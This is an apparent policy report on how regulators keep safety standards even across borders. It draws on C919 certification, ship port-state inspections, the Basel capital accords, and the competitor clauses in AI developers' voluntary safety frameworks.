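Boeing is an awkward example for this argument because it still had further MAX variants and the 777X to certify, and it needed the FAA's cooperation on production every month. The long wait for the MAX 7 shows how damaging lost trust can be, yet that prospect did not prevent the deception. Employees worried about missing this year's target may give little thought to their company's future approvals.

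A continuing relationship can also make the regulator more lenient. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. An AI regulator that dealt with the same few developers every month could come under similar pressure.

Frequent approvals would also leave the regulator less time for each review. If the chance of catching a deception fell from one in two to one in ten, the firm with ten approvals to come would expect to lose only 10, the same as the firm with two. Frequent approvals would make developers more honest only if the regulator had enough staff to examine each model properly.

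## What does the C919 show about certification by one country alone?

China certified the C919, its competitor to the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX, without waiting for Europe or the United States. Four years later, Chinese airlines fly it at home and on a few routes abroad, but no foreign airline does. Chinese demand has been enough to launch the aircraft, but its manufacturer is still seeking European approval because airlines and lessors elsewhere want that approval before they buy.

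### From Chinese approval to European tests

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) makes the C919. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued its type certificate in September 2022, and the first commercial flight was in May 2023, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (Yu, 2026). By July 2026 COMAC had delivered 37 of the jets, all to Chinese airlines, as reported in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026, South China Morning Post).

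EASA began validating the C919 before the CAAC had finished certifying it. An EASA spokesperson told AviTrader (2022) that the two agencies had been working in parallel for years. COMAC hoped for European approval in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, ruled that out. He estimated approval "within three to six years", according to Business Recorder (2025), which would put it between 2028 and 2031.

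Two EASA pilots flew the C919 in Shanghai in November 2025, and Air Data News later reported that EASA pilots and technicians were in the city almost permanently. In July 2026 two unnamed sources told Chen that the flight tests were coming to an end and that the pilots had found "no major hardware risks". The pilots had deliberately stalled and spun the aircraft to see how it behaved. These tests are part of the third of four certification steps. In the fourth, according to Aviation A2Z, EASA reviews overall compliance, settles any open findings and issues the certificate. Chen's sources warned that approval was not imminent, and finding no major hardware risks does not rule out smaller faults or problems with software or paperwork.

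EASA has disclosed much less. In May 2026 it described the work as "progressing with the full cooperation of COMAC and the CAAC" but declined to say when it would finish, according to Reuters' *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* (2026). On 20 November, Wu still called Western validation a multi-year process in *Beyond Western Validation* (2026).

American approval looks further off than European approval. Observers widely regard European certification as the C919's most viable route to acceptance outside China, according to Air Data News. The FAA did not respond when AviTrader asked in 2022 about possibly validating the jet. China has agreements with both the FAA and EASA, according to the South China Morning Post's *China seeks European approval of C919*, but an agreement only provides a procedure for seeking approval. COMAC's smaller jet, the ARJ21,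 entered service in 2016 and still had no FAA certificate eight years later, according to Fortune (2024).

### Where the C919 can fly

The C919's Chinese type certificate allows Chinese airlines to fly it on any domestic route. They can also fly it abroad under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, because it stays on the Chinese register. China Eastern began flying it between Shanghai and Hong Kong in January 2025. The first scheduled international service, Air China's daily flight from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, started on 12 August 2026.

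The choice of Ulaanbaatar shows that this expansion has been cautious. Zhu Keli, a Chinese economist quoted in China Daily's *C919 prepares for 1st regular intl flight* (2026), mentioned China and Mongolia's established cooperation on airworthiness and the route's moderate distance. The aircraft can return to Beijing the same day, so Chinese technicians can deal with a fault quickly.

Selling the C919 to a foreign airline is harder because the airline's own aviation authority would normally have to accept the design first. Business Recorder reports that most countries require their airlines to fly models approved by a major regulator such as EASA or the FAA, so Western airlines cannot fly COMAC's jets at present. Lessors, which buy aircraft and rent them to airlines, have told reporters that they want European validation before considering the C919. A lessor needs to move an aircraft to a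 new customer when a lease ends, and it can't easily do that if only a few countries accept the type.

### Acceptance country by country

COMAC has made more progress abroad with the C909, formerly the ARJ21. This regional jet has about 90 seats and competes in a different part of the market from the C919. Wu counts nine C909s flying for airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, where they have carried more than 700,000 passengers. News reports of "Chinese jets" in foreign fleets refer to the C909, not the C919.

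The CAAC has had to seek acceptance from one authority at a time because it has no European or American approval to cite. The table summarises Wu's account.

| Country | What the authority has done | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Approved the C909's operation after evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights | TransNusa, five C909s by late 2025 |
| Laos | Issued a type acceptance certificate for the C909 | Lao Airlines, two C909s |
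| Brunei | Accepted the C909's airworthiness | None flying yet |
| Cambodia | Signed a cooperation memorandum in July 2026 | Air Cambodia, 20 C909s on order |
| Thailand | Signed a memorandum on 9 November 2026 on accepting products that the CAAC has approved | None flying yet |

Vietnam is a special case because Chengdu Airlines, a Chinese company, supplies VietJet's two C909s along with their crews and maintenance, and keeps control of the operation. This arrangement is closer to a Chinese airline flying abroad than to an export sale.

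The memorandum with Thailand may matter more in the long run because it covers CAAC-approved products in general and could also help the C919, but it does not approve any aircraft. Wu notes that each of these agreements gives applicants a clearer path but leaves the final decision to the national authority.

This route can also become expensive. If ten authorities each asked for 100 hours of proving flights, as Indonesia did, COMAC and its customers would fly 1,000 hours, more than the 900 Airbus flew in the entire A321XLR test programme. One European validation could spare COMAC much of this repetition, because many smaller authorities would base their own reviews on it.

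Malaysia illustrates the limits of approval by individual countries. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar* (Chen, 2026) quotes Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Airlines' parent company, Malaysia Aviation Group. He called Western certification the "preferred milestone" and thought an opportunity for the C919 might come in 2035 or later. The certification would have to satisfy Malaysia "and other countries that we fly to", many of which rely on European and American assessments. The Chicago Convention should in principle protect a Malaysian aircraft that meets the minimum standards, but an airline planning a whole network may not want to find out at each destination whether that protection holds.

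### Is the C919 less safe without validation?

EASA has not finished reviewing the C919 and has not rejected the design, so the lack of a European certificate is not evidence that the aircraft is unsafe. One source told the South China Morning Post that EASA's pilots had assessed the aircraft as safe after their flights in November 2025.

China's rules also follow much the same model as Western ones. EASA's validation guidance (2021) refers to Chinese regulations 23, 25, 27, 29, 33 and 35, whose numbers match the American parts for the same kinds of product. Part 25, for example, covers large airliners in both systems. Chinese and Western authorities also require the same sequence of maintenance checks, from the light "A" to the heavy "D". China Southern finished the first "C" check on its C919s in May 2026, after three weeks and 6,000 hours of work. *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks'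 as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026) reports that the results should help persuade EASA that the aircraft will last.

Two authorities with similar rules may not check compliance equally well, and the 737 MAX showed that even the FAA's checks can be inadequate. The most informative evidence would be a list of the design changes and extra tests that EASA has requested. If EASA asked for little beyond what the CAAC had already required, the two systems probably gave similar assurance. A long list of new failure analyses would suggest that the Chinese certificate was based on less evidence, although some requests could reflect differences between the two sets of rules.

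### A home market large enough to stand alone

One reading of the C919's history is that a country with enough customers can leave the common regime, and the plane's orders support this. COMAC signed contracts for 210 C919s at the Zhuhai air show on 7 December 2026, all with Chinese airlines or leasing companies, according to *国产大飞机C919获得超200架订单* (Wang, 2026). That is more than five times as many as it had delivered by July.

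COMAC plans to build 150 aircraft a year by 2028 and 200 by 2030, according to *Comac erhält Großaufträge für C919* (2026). COMAC's market forecast, quoted by Wang, puts the Chinese passenger fleet at 10,306 aircraft in twenty years. Even if COMAC built 200 C919s a year throughout that period, the 4,000 aircraft would make up less than 40% of the fleet. The forecast also counts larger and smaller aircraft and some already in service, so the C919 would need a higher share of the sales it can compete for. Still, COMAC could probably keep its factory busy without exporting anything. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reaches the same conclusion.

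This home market gives COMAC an advantage over foreign rivals. COMAC needs only the CAAC's approval to sell to Air China, whereas Airbus needs EASA's and then the CAAC's. The Chinese state also owns both COMAC and the country's largest airlines, so those airlines' orders are weak evidence that independent buyers find COMAC's safety assurance convincing. If the CAAC relaxed a requirement for COMAC, foreign competition and sceptical customers might not stop it. The same could happen with Chinese AI developers, who also have a large domestic market.

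But China has not left the common regime. It kept the structure of the international rules and invited EASA to examine the C919 while its own certification was under way. It also depends on foreign airliners. Chinese airlines fly more than 2,300 Airbus aircraft, according to Xinhua's *Airbus' first delivery from new China assembly line highlights supply chain resilience* (2026), or about sixty for every C919 delivered by July. The CAAC therefore has to keep working with Western authorities whether or not COMAC exports anything. A country could certify its own aircraft alone much more easily than it could stop using foreign ones.

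### The pull of exports

COMAC is seeking EASA certification because it wants to export its aircraft. It forecasts that in twenty years about 80% of the world's passenger aircraft will belong to airlines outside China. The CAAC has publicly said it aims to send Chinese civil aircraft abroad, and it has recruited Chinese airlines to help with the European tests. A manufacturer that wanted to sell only at home would have little reason to answer a foreign authority's questions for years, or to let that authority's pilots test the aircraft at its limits.

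EASA's requirements matter even in countries where it has no power. Malaysia Aviation Group would not need EASA's permission to buy a C919, but its preference for EASA certification gives COMAC a reason to meet European requirements. Smaller authorities and airlines save themselves work by relying on an authority they trust, so that authority can influence assurance well beyond its borders.

So far, though, the pull has been slow and incomplete. COMAC put the C919 into service more than two years before EASA's pilots began flying it in Shanghai. COMAC's website listed 815 orders in October 2022, according to AviTrader. Even at 200 aircraft a year, COMAC would need about five years to fill those orders and the 210 from Zhuhai. For now, it loses few sales by waiting for EASA certification, because it could not build the additional aircraft anyway.

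The country-by-country agreements could further weaken COMAC's incentive to satisfy EASA. If enough Asian authorities accepted the CAAC's certificate directly, COMAC could export without EASA's approval. It has already done so on a small scale with the C909. It is uncertain whether this can work for the C919, because the larger aircraft has to compete with two established aircraft families that every major authority accepts.

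### Does validation protect Airbus and Boeing?

A less charitable reading is that Europe is using validation to keep out a competitor. ChinaTravelNews calls EASA's estimate of three to six years "more like a strategic buffer for Europe" than a purely technical process. Incumbents benefit from the delay, whatever the reason. Ryanair, Europe's largest low-cost airline, said in 2025 that it might cancel hundreds of Boeing orders if tariffs raised prices, and openly considered COMAC as an alternative. That threat would give Ryanair more leverage in price negotiations if the airline could legally fly the C919.

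The length of the process is not good evidence of protectionism. Aviacionaldia (2025) considers the timeline normal because certifying a commercial aircraft typically takes five to eight years. Formal cooperation on the C919 began around 2021, so approval between 2028 and 2031 would mean seven to ten years. Seven years is within the usual range, but the comparison is generous to EASA because that range is for a full certification, and validation should involve much less checking. However, EASA has never validated a COMAC airliner and has had much less chance to learn how far it can rely on the CAAC than on the FAA, so we would expect closer checking under its ordinary procedures.

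Demand from European airlines also seems weak. According to Fortune, Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting head, said in early 2024 that none had asked the agency to speed up the C919's approval. There were also few C919s to keep out of Europe, since ChinaTravelNews cites a 2025 projection of 18, compared with 654 A320neos and 448 737 MAXs. If protection were the motive, it would have had little effect on sales so far, though the effect could be much larger once COMAC can build 200 a year.

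China appears to have responded to the delay by holding up Airbus deliveries. In early 2026 the CAAC withheld the final approval that new Airbus jets need to enter the country, and two people familiar with the matter said it seemed to be pressing European regulators over the C919, according to Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026). The hold-up affected about 20 aircraft. Airbus had its worst first quarter for deliveries since 2009. Its stock of unsold and undelivered aircraft rose by around €5 billion, and it blamed the halt for most of the increase. Its chief executive spoke only of an "administrative topic" and said on 28 April that it was resolved.

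After a similar American threat against Bombardier, Canada approved the Gulfstreams within four weeks. EASA had still not approved the C919 by late November, seven months after Airbus reported that the problem was over. EASA may have expanded its presence in Shanghai in response to the pressure, but flight testing would have required that anyway. Tang (2026), in *EU isn't just selling aircraft to China. It's helping strengthen a competitor*, sees China's large Airbus orders as another form of leverage. If so, China can offer sales as well as withhold them, and the pressure on EASA's independence will be greatest when it makes its final decision.

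Protectionism could still explain the delay. EASA could apply a requirement more strictly to the C919 than it had to Airbus, and outsiders would not notice. To find out, they would need to compare the questions EASA asked COMAC with those it asked a Western manufacturer about a similar design. On the public evidence, a cautious review of an unfamiliar manufacturer explains the delay at least as well.

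### Engines as a second source of leverage

Foreign governments can also stop the C919 without ruling on its safety. Its LEAP-1C engines come from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. During the 2025 trade dispute, the Trump administration suspended exports of these engines and related technology to China, and later allowed them again. CAPA reports that COMAC's deliveries fell 35% in 2026, as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and electronics.

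An export ban on engines can do COMAC more harm than a refusal to validate the C919. Without European approval, COMAC loses potential customers abroad, but an engine ban would also stop it from delivering to customers in China. China's domestic market is large enough for it to certify an airliner alone, but it still needs foreign engines to build the C919.

China is developing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, and Yu reports that the CAAC may certify it in 2027 or 2028. Fitting it to the C919 would be a major design change. Engineers would have to recheck how the engine affects structural loads, the airflow over the wings and the flight controls. EASA would then have to assess a substantially different aircraft, with an engine that has no record in airline service. COMAC could therefore reduce its dependence on American export licences only by doing more work to gain approval abroad.

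Russia faces a harsher version of this choice, because Western sanctions since 2022 have cut its aircraft industry off from Western parts. Its earlier experience with exports is also a warning to COMAC. Wu writes that slow deliveries of spare parts grounded aircraft and badly hurt foreign sales of the Sukhoi Superjet 100, a Russian regional jet. COMAC has tried to avoid this problem by sending engineers to Indonesia and Laos months before the first C909s arrived. A foreign airline needs confidence that an aircraft will keep flying for decades, and a certificate from any authority provides only part of that confidence.

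## How have shipping and banking tried to keep a shared burden even?

Shipowners and banks can escape strict rules more easily than aircraft manufacturers can. A shipowner can register a ship in a country with lenient inspectors and keep trading on the same routes, and an international bank answers mainly to its home country's supervisors. In response, ports have been allowed to inspect and detain foreign ships. Banking has relied on governments to adopt the same minimum rules and enforce them on their own banks.

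### How shipowners choose a flag

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, known as the flag state. The flag state is mainly responsible for enforcing international standards on the ship's safety, pollution and working conditions. Governments negotiate most of these standards through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency.

A closed registry admits only ships with a real connection to the country, such as local owners or a local crew. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships in return for fees, and critics call its flag a "flag of convenience". The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* puts open registries' share of world tonnage at 5% in 1950, 25% in 1980 and 72% in 2021. At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together registered about 45% of the world fleet's carrying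 capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

Owners have several reasons to register abroad. In *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, Luo, Fan and Li studied 48,477 ships using data from around 2009 and found that 54% flew a foreign flag. Strict rules on the crew's nationality made operators more likely to leave their home registry. China, for example, required an all-Chinese crew, while Panama and Liberia had no nationality requirement. Higher taxes at home also encouraged operators to leave, and among open registries, low registration fees attracted ships.

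The evidence on safety is mixed. Operators from countries with closed registries preferred flags with looser enforcement, but also flags that lost fewer ships. They tended to register their better ships abroad, while operators from countries with open registries tended to register their worse ones abroad. Operators from closed-registry countries also preferred flags with fewer port inspections. They may have wanted to avoid scrutiny or to have a flag with a good reputation, since ports focus inspections on ships from flags with bad records.

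*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* is more pessimistic, concluding that avoiding responsibility, under global competition, is a dominant motive for using flags of convenience and for placing each ship in its own subsidiary. If a ship causes an expensive accident, its subsidiary may have no other assets to pay with. An article in ThePrint by the same author adds that ships are significantly more likely to move to a new subsidiary in the three months after a detention. Liability does little to discourage an owner from cutting safety assurance if the owner can limit its losses this way.

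### How ports inspect foreign ships

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit. European maritime authorities set up the first regional system in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. It now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, but the others suspended Russia in May 2022. The memorandum's preamble leaves the main responsibility with flag states but recognises that ports also have to act against substandard ships (Paris MoU, 1982).

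The preamble also mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. If Rotterdam inspected ships strictly and Antwerp did not, some shipowners would choose Antwerp, and Rotterdam would have a reason to relax its inspections. Common procedures therefore protect both strict ports and careful shipowners from losing business to laxer competitors.

The members inspect only some of the ships that arrive, using a risk profile for each one. Their computer system recalculates the profile daily from the ship's type, age and flag, the company that operates it, its record over the previous 36 months and the private organisation that surveyed it for the flag state. Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the time between routine inspections at five to six months for a high-risk ship, 10 to 12 for a standard one and 24 to 36 for a low-risk one. A sign of trouble can lead to an inspection at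 any time.

An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and looks around the bridge, engine room, living quarters and other areas. If there are clear grounds for concern, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. High-risk ships always get a wider inspection, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. Under the IMO's latest procedures, inspectors are supposed to be less tolerant of "paper compliance", according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026).

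If the inspector finds a clear hazard, the port detains the ship until the owner corrects it or the authority decides that the ship can sail safely. Repeated detentions lead to a ban from the ports of every member. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), a British notice, gives minimum periods of three months for a first ban, 12 for a second and 24 for a third. A further detention leads to permanent exclusion. A ban stays with the ship even if the owner sells it, moves it to a new subsidiary or changes its flag.

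Bans are a much stronger deterrent than short detentions. Suppose a ship earns $20,000 a day and its owner saves $200,000 a year by neglecting maintenance. A five-day detention costs $100,000 in lost earnings, so the owner still profits from the neglect. A three-month ban could cost about $1.8 million, although the owner would lose less if the ship could operate outside the region.

### White, grey and black lists

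The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records 16,474 inspections. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60% of them and detained ships in 688 cases. The detention rate rose from 3.86% in 2023 to 4.03% in 2024 and 4.18% in 2025. Ports also banned 19 ships in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

The Paris MoU treats the rising detention rate as a possible warning that ships are getting worse. But inspectors target risky ships, so the rate doesn't measure the average ship's condition. It could also rise because inspectors have become better at choosing which ships to examine. The organisation found no single type of deficiency that explained the increase.

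Each year the Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists based on their ships' detentions over three years. The 2025 report lists 40 flags as white, 19 as grey and 10 as black. In 2025, 1.6% of inspections of Dutch-flagged ships led to detention, compared with 4.7% for Liberia and 34.3% for Cameroon.

The calculation starts from a yardstick of 7%. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

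0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and those in between go on the grey list. The formula allows for chance, because a flag with few inspections might have a good or bad record through luck.

This makes it harder for a small flag to reach the white list. South Korea had nine detentions in 219 inspections, a rate of 4.1%, but is on the grey list because its lower limit was just under nine. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, a rate of 5.9%, and is on the white list because its lower limit was 369. The yardstick is also well above the overall detention rate, so a large registry can have a worse detention rate than average and still be on the white list.

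A ship can have a low-risk profile only if its flag is on the white list and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. The flags that qualify from July 2026 include Panama but not South Korea. A well-run Korean ship therefore cannot get the longest interval between inspections, even though an equally good Panamanian ship can. The same formula applies to every flag, but it puts the Korean ship at a disadvantage unrelated to its own safety. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method for rating flags in July 2027.

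The lists have nevertheless given registries a reason to compete on safety. Ports inspect ships from registries with good records less often, which saves owners time, so a good record helps a registry attract customers. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that Panama, which had been under pressure from competing registries, came off the grey list in July 2026 after several years on it. The change followed a government-backed effort to remove substandard ships from its registry.

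Panama's recovery also shows that not every open registry is unsafe. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries received no more than one unfavourable mark out of 19 in the shipping industry's own assessment. An association of shipowners has reasons to be generous to the registries its members use, but all five are also on the Paris MoU's white list.

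### No more favourable treatment

An international convention normally binds only the states that join it, so a flag state could try to attract shipowners by staying out and offering them cheaper operation. The Paris MoU closes this gap by requiring its members to ensure that "no more favourable treatment is given to ships of non-Parties", according to the text reproduced on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv.

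Suppose two ships carry grain to Rotterdam, one under the flag of a state that has joined a convention on crew conditions and the other under the flag of a state that has not. Without the clause, the second ship could spend less on its crew's food and medical care and charge a lower price. With the clause, Dutch inspectors require both ships to meet the convention's standards to use the port.

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has a similar clause. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Is the MLC 2006 relevant for shipowners* gives the clause's purpose as creating a "level playing field", so that ships from states that ratified the convention are not at a competitive disadvantage. Governments can therefore adopt a stricter standard without waiting for every flag state to do the same, if enough important ports enforce it.

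The clause's effect still depends on the port state. Under the Paris Memorandum, each authority applies only conventions that are in force and that its country has joined, and only amendments its country has accepted. If the Netherlands accepted a new amendment and a neighbouring country did not, the same ship could face different requirements in their ports.

### Do inspections make ships safer?

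Several studies suggest that port inspections help, though the studies measure different things. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeated inspections, the number of deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection.

Part of that fall in deficiencies may have happened anyway. If inspectors choose a ship when it is in unusually bad condition, it will often look better at the next inspection even if the first had no effect. Owners may also repair what inspectors are likely to check and neglect the rest, so a shorter list of deficiencies is encouraging but doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

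Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, came closer to measuring accidents. They combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured values of ships, cargo and liabilities, and estimated that an inspection saves $70,000 to $190,000 in accident costs on average, with a median of $20,000 to $45,000. The average is much higher than the median because a few inspections save far more than the rest. Savings were larger for older and bigger ships, which supports choosing ships for inspection by risk.

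Claims about the effect of inspections on whole regions are weaker. The Tokyo MoU, a similar system in Asia and the Pacific, made 35,546 inspections in 2025. It cites a falling casualty rate and its correlation with the detention rate as proof that inspections work (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But better navigation equipment or newer ships could also have reduced casualties. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) credit inspections with a major role in reducing accidents but accept that they cannot prevent every hazard (*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*).

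None of these results isolates the effect of making the rules uniform. To do that, researchers would need to compare ports or periods with similar inspections but different treatment of ships from states outside a convention. If the clause works as intended, those ships should improve the most, and owners should become less interested in registering ships in states that have refused to join.

### Tankers that stay out of port

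The system can do little about ships that never enter its members' ports. The most important examples are in the shadow fleet, a loose term for tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often with hidden owners and doubtful insurance. Such a tanker might load in Russia and sail past several European countries on its way to a buyer in Asia. A spill could damage those countries' coasts, but their port inspectors would have had no routine opportunity to examine the ship.

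The Paris MoU warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight may be substandard and can pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. It also reports a rise in fraudulent certificates and in "false flags", meaning ships that claim a registration they do not have. A list of flags by performance is of little use against such ships.

Sanctions have made this problem worse. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* links sanctions and tighter regulation to a surge in the shadow fleet and in ships that repeatedly change flags. Governments are working through the IMO on ship registration guidelines, partly to deal with fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that the guidelines will not be mandatory.

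Owners of these tankers can save money on maintenance and insurance, as in the erosion argument, but their main commercial advantage is that they accept cargo that law-abiding owners refuse. Stricter inspection in European ports would not remove that advantage, and it could encourage some owners to avoid those ports, since a port's power to enforce a standard depends on ships needing to go there.

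### Why banks agreed on equal capital

Banks can gain an advantage over their rivals by holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Owners usually expect a higher return than depositors, so a bank that holds more capital for safety may have to charge more for its loans. Suppose owners expect 12% a year and depositors 4%. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits needs to earn $4.64 a year to cover these costs. A bank that uses $4 of capital and $96 of deposits needs to earn $4.32 and can offer a cheaper loan.

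In the 1980s, Japanese banks were expanding quickly with less capital than many American ones. American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, but a stricter rule for American banks alone would have put them at a disadvantage. In 1987 the American and British authorities proposed a common standard for their own banks. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, which gave Japan a reason to join a wider agreement.

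The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from large economies, published the Basel Accord in July 1988. It required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A $100 loan to a company generally needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage needed $4. The Accord's first aim was to make the banking system more stable, and its second was "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

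The same percentage could place different burdens on banks because countries could define capital differently. Japan let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement. A bank that had bought shares for $100 and saw them rise to $300 could add $90 to its capital without raising money. American rules did not allow this at the time.

*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1994) compared how Japan and the United States applied the Accord and concluded that it had done little to even out competition, because accounting, tax and government support also affect what a bank pays for funds. For instance, depositors may accept low interest rates from a weak bank if they expect the government to rescue it, and equal capital requirements don't remove that advantage.

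In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, Wagster (1996) tested whether the Accord had removed Japanese banks' advantage. He measured how bank shares in several countries responded to events leading up to the Accord. If investors had expected the advantage to disappear, Japanese banks' shares should have lost value relative to the market. Instead, their shareholders gained, and Wagster concluded that the Accord had not removed the advantage.

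Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what happened. When the Japanese stock market collapsed in the 1990s, the gains that had counted as capital shrank, and the rule that had helped Japanese banks now weakened them. But the two studies reached similar conclusions by very different methods, which is good reason to doubt that the Accord made competition even.

### What happens when a large country waits

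The Basel Committee has revised its standards several times, most extensively after the 2008 financial crisis. The standards have no legal force until each government writes them into its own rules. The committee reviews those rules and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine a country that weakens or postpones the standards.

A government that moves first may therefore put its own banks at a disadvantage, so the erosion argument applies to governments as well as firms. Suppose three large economies agree to raise the capital requirement on a type of loan from $4 to $8 per $100 on the same day. If one postpones, its banks keep the advantage of 32 cents per $100 from the earlier example. The second may then postpone to protect its own banks, which gives the third even more reason to wait. Each can honestly say it supports the standard and will adopt it when the others do.

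The table compares how the three industries deal with this problem.

| | Who controls access | Who inspects | What happens if a major state does not adopt the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The importing country's authority | The home authority, with selected checks by the importer | The importer's own requirements still apply |
| Ships | The port state | The flag state or an organisation acting for it, then the port | Ports that have adopted the standard can still apply it to that state's ships |
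| International banks | The host country, for local branches and subsidiaries | Mainly the home supervisor | Its banks may gain an advantage, which gives other states a reason to wait |

A port can impose its standard on every competitor that wants to trade there, because their ships have to enter the port to deliver cargo. A country that hosts a foreign bank can also set conditions for the bank's local business, but a company can often avoid those conditions by borrowing from a bank's office abroad. Frontier AI is closer to banking, because a customer can use a model that runs on computers in another country.

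## How do voluntary AI safety frameworks respond to competitors?

At least six AI companies have written safety frameworks that take rivals' models into account, and some let the company do less on safety if a rival does. Developers have also loosened some of their promises, and in the clearest case the company blamed competition. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot each accepted a delay or a loss of performance for safety, although no authority had ordered it.

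### What a framework contains and who controls it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares developers' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the frameworks commonly describe tests and safeguards, set a timetable for testing, and set conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group reviews test results and recommends a response, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, which required stronger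 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on a model's risks to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its procedures, but the firm does not judge whether Anthropic's safety decisions were right.

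Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer can change the requirements it has to meet. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. It will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. It published the change but did not need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

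California law and the EU's Code of Practice now call for safety frameworks, but developers can still leave important points unspecified. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI can therefore promise a safeguard without saying how strong the evidence for it will be.

### Which versions are in force

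Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The table gives the latest known version of six developers' frameworks and the date on which each was still current.

| Developer | Version | Current on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
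| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | October 2025 |
| xAI | Published framework | October 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Published framework | October 2025 |

The last four entries are more than a year old, and frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic's policy page lists version 3.4 as the latest, the fifth it had issued since February (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is rewriting its framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) links the decision to Astra's cyber capability.

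Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, was the only Chinese organisation among the thirteen. Moonshot and Alibaba, which sell models that compete with American ones, were not on the list.

### Competitor clauses at six companies

Williams and colleagues found provisions on competitors' models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six companies relied on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk compared with some baseline. A model that helps people make weapons adds a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but it seems to add much less if the baseline includes a rival's model that already gives the same help.

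OpenAI's clause, which it introduced in April 2025, is the most detailed. It covers a rival that releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
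2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

The clause was probably still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI applied the same framework to Astra. OpenAI responded to Astra's capability by adding safeguards, and the clause would have been of little use to it if no rival had yet released such a model. A developer behind the leader has more opportunities to use a clause like this. The race models and the experiment described earlier suggest that some trailing developers are also more tempted to cut assurance.

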